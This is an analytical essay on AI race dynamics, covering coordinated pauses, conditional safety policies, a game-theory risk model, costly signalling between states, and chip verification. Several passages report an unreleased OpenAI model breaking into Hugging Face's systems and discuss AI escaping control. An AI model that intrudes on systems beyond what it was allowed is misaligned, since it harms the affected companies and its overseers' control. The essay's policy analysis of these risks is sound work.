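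Companies that want to slow down together face a difficulty that governments do not, because under competition law two companies that agree to hold back products may look like a cartel. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright and judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs their harms against their benefits. In March 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published a proposal that regulators promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. In a later Lawfare article, the same writer argues that the legal problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

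Investors might also punish a company that slows down, though Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced in November that it had delayed training its next model, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence against the claim that shareholders would never accept a delay.

### Fear of a rival as a reason to start a company

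In May 2015 Sam Altman made a case for racing Google to build AI. He wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing it, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" run as a nonprofit, and OpenAI began that December.

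Musk's suspicion was stronger. He wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he thought its victory would put one mind in charge of the world. In September 2017 two other OpenAI founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear of a dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They then objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let him become a dictator himself.

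These emails became public through Musk's legal fight with OpenAI, and each side had reason to publish the ones that helped it. They are still fairly good evidence of the founders' motives, because the founders wrote them privately and before OpenAI had much to sell. But they are poor evidence about Google, since they record the founders' fears, not DeepMind's plans. OpenAI did make Google hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed out a competing chatbot, although the threat to Google's search business would also explain that.

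Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry by publishing its safety methods and making competitors match its practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice.

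Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei's account is weaker evidence of motive than the OpenAI emails, because he published it years later as the head of a company with shareholders.

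### Safety policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
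- admit publicly that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

Critics singled out the clause at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The clause's wording may have changed since.

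Anthropic has moved further from unconditional promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from stricter standards that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It promises to keep to the stricter standards only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

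According to the policy, no competitor has yet forced this choice on Anthropic, but one is likely enough to do so that Anthropic should prepare for it. Anthropic gave up its earlier promise because of this forecast of how rivals will behave.

The two policies have different weaknesses. If every company followed OpenAI's rule, all of them would keep strict safeguards until one stopped, and then the rest could loosen theirs. If every company followed Anthropic's, each might wait for proof that the others had reached the higher standard, so none would reach it first. Anthropic does expect to meet some of the stricter standards anyway.

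Both policies also depend on how much danger a second careless company adds. It may add little danger of misuse, since a criminal who can already use one unguarded model gains less from another. It adds more danger of losing control, because each company's AI could escape separately. Suppose a rival's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company's own AI has a 2% chance with safeguards and 10% without. If the risks are independent, dropping the safeguards raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 12% to 19%. OpenAI could hardly call that increase insignificant, so its third condition should rule out dropping them.

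### A model in which the most reckless firm sets the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a competition in which the least careful company determines whether a catastrophe happens. Each company chooses how powerful to let its AI become. AI that reaches a certain level of power causes a catastrophe for everyone, but nobody knows what that level is. If no company reaches it, they compete for a prize, and more powerful AI gives a better chance of winning. A catastrophe is worth −1 to every company, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth a positive amount that can differ between companies.

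In any stable outcome of this game where no firm chooses at random, all the firms allow their AIs the same level of power. A firm that was more careful than its rivals would be less likely to win and no safer, since the danger depends only on the most powerful AI. The firm that values winning most sets the risk for all of them, because it has the strongest reason to allow more power.

Suppose winning is worth 0.1, which makes a catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to how powerful the AIs are allowed to be. A firm whose AI is 10% more powerful than its only rival's wins 57% of the time if advantages matter moderately, and 95% if they are decisive. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome.

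| Firms | Advantage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, both valuing victory at 0.1 | Moderate | 7% |
| Three, all valuing victory at 0.1 | Moderate | 6% |
| Ten, all valuing victory at 0.1 | Moderate | About 3% |
| Three, one of them valuing victory at 0.5 | Moderate | 22% |
| Two, both valuing victory at 0.1 | Decisive | 42% |

A single firm would take no risk in this example, because it would have nobody to beat. The risk is highest with two firms, because a small increase in power is less likely to win the prize when there are more competitors. But any new firm might be the one that values victory at 0.5, so a real industry would not necessarily become safer as it grew. The model also has a worse stable outcome, in which every firm takes as much risk as possible because the others do.

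Polborn assumes that firms know how much their rivals want to win. If they had to guess, assuming the worst could do as much damage as a rival who really was reckless. Three firms that each valued victory at 0.1 would accept a 22% risk instead of 6% if each acted on the belief that one of the others valued it at 0.5. If one firm really were reckless, an outsider could not identify it from its safeguards, because the careful firms would have copied them.

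### Attempts at restraint in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it later had 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. According to the statement, competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

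John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In a trust dilemma, common knowledge is useful even if every company wants restraint, because each also has to know that the others want it. But an aggressor could sign too, since signing a letter takes little effort.

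OpenAI slowed down on its own in August. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government help. VandeHei and Allen recount that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the direction. Jensen Huang,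 the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. On September 29, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

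The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates how much such waits would delay two milestones if companies kept to them throughout an intelligence explosion.

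| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates would be wrong if that group's model were wrong, but they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain.

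### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

This is a reasonable objection to mandatory audits and risk assessments if they cover small developers. Anthropic says in its policy that regulators should try to spare those developers, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, because few small businesses train such models.

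A waiting period could still protect the leader from its large competitors. If all of them slow down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his September proposal, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. But an AI company's lead may grow faster if it can use its best model to build the next one, so the leader might lose the most from a waiting period. Whether the plan favours Anthropic depends on which effect is larger.

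### Telling fear from commercial motive

A company that fears a worse rival and a company that only wants customers would both hire the best researchers, raise a lot of money and release strong products. Karpf notes in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's IPO. Going ahead with it fits a commercial motive, but a company that feared a rival would also need money for chips.

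Fear explains OpenAI's founding emails better than commercial motives do, since Altman proposed a nonprofit and argued about who should control the technology. Commercial motives better explain Google's hurried response to ChatGPT. Either could explain support for joint limits, because a company gives up little if its competitors accept them too.

Neither desperation to beat a worse rival nor concern only for sales explains Anthropic's November delay very well, because a company with either motive would have kept training. The delay suggests that Anthropic is worried about its own AI and about theft. It is weak evidence, though, if it set Anthropic back only a few days and investors liked it. A delay long enough for a competitor to take the lead would be much stronger evidence.

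A better test would be what a company does when its rival becomes less frightening. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company that expects to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do the same. If they did, a company racing out of fear should keep its word, but one that wanted market share would be tempted to get ahead while the others slowed down.

It also matters which rival is winning. Someone who fears losing to a careless competitor should mind losing to a careful one much less. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies, and a company that wanted to keep competing could find fault with its rival's values.

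A frightened company also has a reason to give its best safety methods to the competitor it fears most, because those methods would make that competitor's AI less dangerous. A commercial company would share them only if this helped its reputation or had no downside.

Private records could show more about a company's intentions than any of this behaviour. A court can order a company, but not a hostile government, to hand over its emails. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who might see whether managers who want to skip a safety test talk about a rival's carelessness or its sales. But evaluators could not say what a later chief executive would do with the same AI.

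## Reassuring a rival without being exploited

A government that wants a hostile rival to believe it is peaceful has to supply the evidence itself. Declarations are weak evidence, because an aggressor would make them too. Stronger evidence comes from a costly signal, which is an action an aggressor wouldn't imitate because it would have to sacrifice too much.

### A signal an aggressor would not copy

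Suppose a state that only wants security would gain 10 if its rival trusted it, mostly by spending less on arms. An aggressor would gain 25, because it could catch a trusting rival unprepared. To signal that it can be trusted, either state could make a promise and lose nothing, destroy property and lose 8, or scrap the tanks it would need for an invasion. A security-seeker would lose only 4 by scrapping its tanks, since it never planned to invade, but an aggressor would lose 30. The table shows each state's net gain from each signal if it convinced the rival.

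| | Security-seeker | Aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Make a promise | 10 | 25 |
| Destroy property worth 8 | 2 | 17 |
| Scrap the tanks | 6 | −5 |

An aggressor would copy the first two signals but not the third. Destroying more property would make matters worse. If the signal required destroying property worth 12, a security-seeker would refuse to send it, while an aggressor would send it and still come out 13 ahead. To be convincing, the state therefore has to give up something that an aggressor values much more than a security-seeker does, not just something expensive.

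Real states are less predictable. Suppose the rival sees a 20% chance that the state is an aggressor, and expects 80% of security-seekers but only 10% of aggressors to scrap their tanks. If the state scraps its tanks, the chance that it is an aggressor falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.64), or about 3%. In the earlier example, racing beat simple restraint only above about 9%, so this signal alone would move the rival from racing to restraint. If the state keeps its tanks, the chance rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16), or 53%. A security-seeker that keeps its tanks for a good reason will therefore seem much more likely to be an aggressor than before.

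### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On December 7, 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing troops and river-crossing units.

The choice of units was more informative than the number of troops. NATO's planners had long feared a sudden armoured attack across West Germany, and these units would have led it. Giving them up would have hurt a Soviet leader who was planning such an attack much more than one who wanted only to defend the country.

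The signal did not convince everyone. Even after the cuts, the Soviet Union and its allies would have many more tanks than NATO. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western allies. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, so even an aggressive government might have made the same cuts to save money and recover its strength. Stronger evidence came later that year, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and Gorbachev did not send troops to save them.

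The timing doesn't fit well with Mearsheimer's explanation that Western fear faded because Soviet power collapsed. In November 1988, three years before the Soviet Union broke up, Margaret Thatcher said that the Cold War had ended. But she also said this before the troop cuts, so the cuts were only part of what changed Western minds.

### When a convincing signal is too dangerous

Gorbachev could safely withdraw his tanks because nuclear weapons still protected the Soviet Union from invasion. Many states lack that protection. Evan Montgomery, an American defence analyst, argued in 2006 that signals strong enough to reassure a rival often leave the sender vulnerable.

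The tank example shows why. Suppose the state is also unsure about its rival, and would lose a further 60 by scrapping its tanks if the rival turned out to be an aggressor. Scrapping them is then worth 6 − 60*p* on average, where *p* is the chance that the rival is an aggressor, so the state should do it only if *p* is below 10%. Two security-seekers that each put the chance at 20% would both keep their tanks, and each would become more suspicious of the other as a result. If nuclear weapons limited the further loss to 20, the threshold would rise to 30%, and both could scrap their tanks.

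A state can reduce the risk of being exploited by disarming a little at a time and watching how its rival responds. But an aggressor can take the same small steps without giving up much, so each one is less convincing. The leading country in AI faces the same trade-off. With a lead of about three months, it could pause for a year, which would be very persuasive but would probably put its rival ahead. A six-week pause, like Anthropic's, would be safer but less persuasive.

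### Promising not to dominate

The usual signals work even less well for a country that might gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could build very powerful AI and still reassure other countries that it would not use the AI to threaten their survival. They argue that the United States should, in its own interest, weigh reassurance against other ways of preventing a war, because a frightened adversary might attack first. They do not claim that reassurance is the best of these. They divide costly signals into four kinds, according to when a state bears the loss and whether the loss depends on its later behaviour.

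| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge, which puts its reputation at stake |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Running a nuclear base in another country |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Placing chips in another country's custody |

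The examples of troops and bases come from research on showing a willingness to fight, but Patell and Guest find that sunk and instalment costs are poor ways to show restraint. Suppose a preventive war would do the United States 15 units of harm, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept signalling costs of up to 15 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 115, because it would avoid the war and go on to dominate. Any signal costly enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one.

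Tying hands and reducible costs work differently because they change what a government will want to do later. If a government would lose at least 100 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive one would be no better off doing so. China could therefore rely on such a promise from the United States, even though it would learn nothing from it about American intentions.

Making the penalty that large is hard. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they gained from it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with whoever broke it, but they could do little to a country that had outgrown them all.

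Changes in American law might help somewhat. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike and close the gaps that let presidents delay reporting covert operations. Patell and Guest warn that the wording would matter, because a bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI attack might meet neither condition. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. They expect each of these measures to be inadequate on its own.

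Chips could serve as a larger stake. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The host could hold the chips indefinitely, so that the United States could not delay an attack until they were returned. But an American government strong enough to dominate China might be strong enough to take the chips back. The penalty could instead be automatic. For example, a switch could cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike.

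#### Removing the option

The most ambitious proposals, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make domination impossible rather than just less worthwhile. Developers might build AI that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to help attack another country no matter who asked. Engineers might build weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, or a missile that disabled itself when it entered a rival's airspace.

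Nobody can yet make AI refuse such requests reliably. Even if someone could, an AI that would not design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, or help to build a successor that would design them. If weapons were designed to fire only after an attack, the United States might fake an attack to unlock its own, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that only has to detect its location would be easier to trust than one that has to determine who started a war.

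### Shifting power and changing minds

All these proposals face two obstacles. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a loss that restrains a country today may matter little once AI has made it far richer and stronger. A government therefore could not reassure its rivals simply by scrapping tanks, as Gorbachev did. An aggressor that expected a decisive strategic advantage would give up little by scrapping its tanks, so doing so would no longer distinguish it from a security-seeker.

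The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions may change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so nobody's record shows how they would use it.

Patell and Guest still think restraint could work, because a real adversary would be unsure about much besides American intentions. In the earlier example of their model, China held back as long as it saw no more than a 15% chance that the United States would dominate it. If China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the United States would have to signal convincingly that the chance of its using the advantage was no more than 15%. But China saw only a 25% chance that such an advantage was possible and that the United States would get it. China could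 then tolerate up to a 60% chance that the United States would use it, since 0.25 × 0.6 is 0.15, so much weaker signals would be enough.

China will probably become less uncertain as AI improves, so a signal that satisfies it now may fail when the United States is visibly close to an advantage. Reassurance can also reveal what a state is planning. Patell and Guest note that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might suggest to an adversary that such weapons were coming.

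### Checking what a rival is building

A promise about AI is easier to believe if others can check it. Patell and Guest explain that an adversary would need to know that the powerful AI systems it is aware of are harmless and that there are no others. Hidden systems are the harder problem, because inspectors can confirm what is in a building they visit, but they can't confirm that there are no other buildings.

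Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count, because few factories can make the most advanced ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of these factories, the chips they produce and the data centres that use them. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and compare the total with the register. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites, though an old stockpile of unregistered chips might escape notice.

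Checking what the chips have been doing is much harder. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later describe the whole training run, and inspectors would test whether the description matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could then learn how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

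#### What the inspectors would learn

Inspection can make the inspected country less safe. A rival could use a list of its data centres to choose targets for a preventive strike. An inspector who knows a laboratory's defences well enough to certify them could help a saboteur get past them, and a detailed record of a training run might let a rival repeat it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal too much, while less intrusive ones don't catch enough of it.

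Hardware-based guarantees are appealing because they might let an inspector get the answer to a question without learning anything else. In the design that Aarne and Petrie discuss, a second processor sits beside the AI chip inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The second processor might confirm, for example, that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size, without disclosing the model or the data.

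Both countries would have to trust the second processor. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. China has shown similar distrust of chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The two countries could design the processor jointly and make each side justify every choice. Or they could fit two processors, one from each side, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differ. Using two might raise the cost of the security from perhaps 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

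Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody altered the chips in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in a thousand, at random, for exhaustive testing. Their formula gives these chances of catching at least one altered chip:

| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This would work well against a secret attempt to train a leading model, which takes many thousands of chips. But it would barely hinder someone trying to smuggle a finished model out of the system, because one altered chip might be enough.

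These guarantees are not ready to support a treaty. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the technology might take several more years to develop. Commercial chips already contain security modules, but Aarne and Petrie expect most of these modules to be too weak to satisfy governments that distrust each other. An agreement made soon would have to rely mainly on registers, satellites and human inspectors.

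### Safer without trusting or racing

A government can also make mistaken trust less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND call their version of this the AGI Rideout strategy. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Its aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep future leaders' options open.

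In the earlier payoff table, restraint was worth 10 against a security-seeker and −100 against an aggressor, while racing was worth 4 and −40. Suppose that adding resilience to restraint lowers the payoff against a security-seeker by 2 and reduces the loss from an aggressor to 35. Restraint with resilience is then worth 8 and −35, which is better than racing against either kind of rival, so even a government using maximin would choose it. But if resilience reduced the loss only to 60, this option would beat racing only when the chance of an aggressor was below about 17%.

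The case for Rideout therefore depends on how well a country could defend itself against a rival with much better AI. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy suits a world in which advantages come gradually and countermeasures have time to work, but it would be far less useful against a sudden, overwhelming lead. It also sets no limit on the pace of development, so it does little to prevent loss of control. Some countermeasures could also frighten a rival, as American missile defence did.

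Rideout would still make reassurance easier. In the tank example, the state could reasonably risk disarming once a mistake would lose it 20 instead of 60. Similarly, a country that could survive being deceived about AI could risk pausing, publishing more or admitting inspectors before it was sure it could trust its rival.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun with much less demanding steps. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). In September, days before Xi's return visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to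 China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical texts that the two governments issued at the end of Xi's visit. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due in November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", but this is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the phrase does not mean that the governments reached an understanding about superintelligence in the usual sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it found no major breakthroughs at the summit.

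The passages on AI do not define an incident or require either country to report one. They also do not provide for inspections or limit what anyone may build. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal that preceded the agreement, called for a voluntary channel for shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control. It recommended using the channel regularly between emergencies, so that it would work when officials needed it, and handling hostile acts by either state outside that channel.

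Agreeing to the channel is weak evidence of a rival's intentions, because an aggressor would lose nothing by agreeing to it. The channel is useful because it can keep accidents from being mistaken for attacks. If OpenAI's model had broken into a Chinese laboratory's systems instead of Hugging Face's, Beijing might have taken the break-in for sabotage, and an early call from Washington could have done a lot to prevent that mistake. A saboteur could make the same call and lie, so the Chinese government would still want evidence from its own investigators.

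#### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes a plan to draw up measures for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi also called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

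Bessent's version goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But his version is an official's spoken summary. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that a general starts a campaign and lets the AI choose the targets. It would be very hard for an outsider to tell which had happened.

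The commitment may hold anyway, because neither government wants a machine to start a war without its permission. It is less reassuring to someone who fears what the other government would deliberately order. The leaders also left the dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Promises and future governments

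An offensive realist would reply that none of these signals binds a future government, and many historical cases support this. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later, under a different president, Russia annexed Crimea. The United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in 2015 and reimposed them in 2018, also under a different president.

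Some signals constrain later leaders, though, because they change the resources those leaders inherit. A Soviet hardliner who replaced Gorbachev could have renounced his speech in an afternoon, but rebuilding the tank divisions and moving them back into Germany would have taken months or years, and American satellites could have observed the buildup. Similarly, a new president could delete a sentence about sovereignty from an AI model specification much faster than he could replace chips that another country had seized.

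A rival may not need a permanent guarantee either. Suppose China thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a restrained American government will give way to an aggressive one, and that the change would last. The chance that this will have happened is 14% after three years and 19% after four. If China were certain that the United States would have a decisive strategic advantage, the risk would pass China's limit of 15% in the fourth year. With the uncertainty in the earlier example, the limit was 60%, which the risk would take 18 years to reach. China could also watch American politics and, until the United States had the advantage, respond if a more hostile government took over.

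The realist's reply is therefore strongest when one country is certain to gain an advantage that it can never lose. Even a small yearly chance that a hostile government will take power there adds up over time to an unacceptable risk, and the rival will have no way to respond when one does. That fear could be addressed only by a guarantee that removed the option to dominate or an agreement that kept either side from gaining the advantage.
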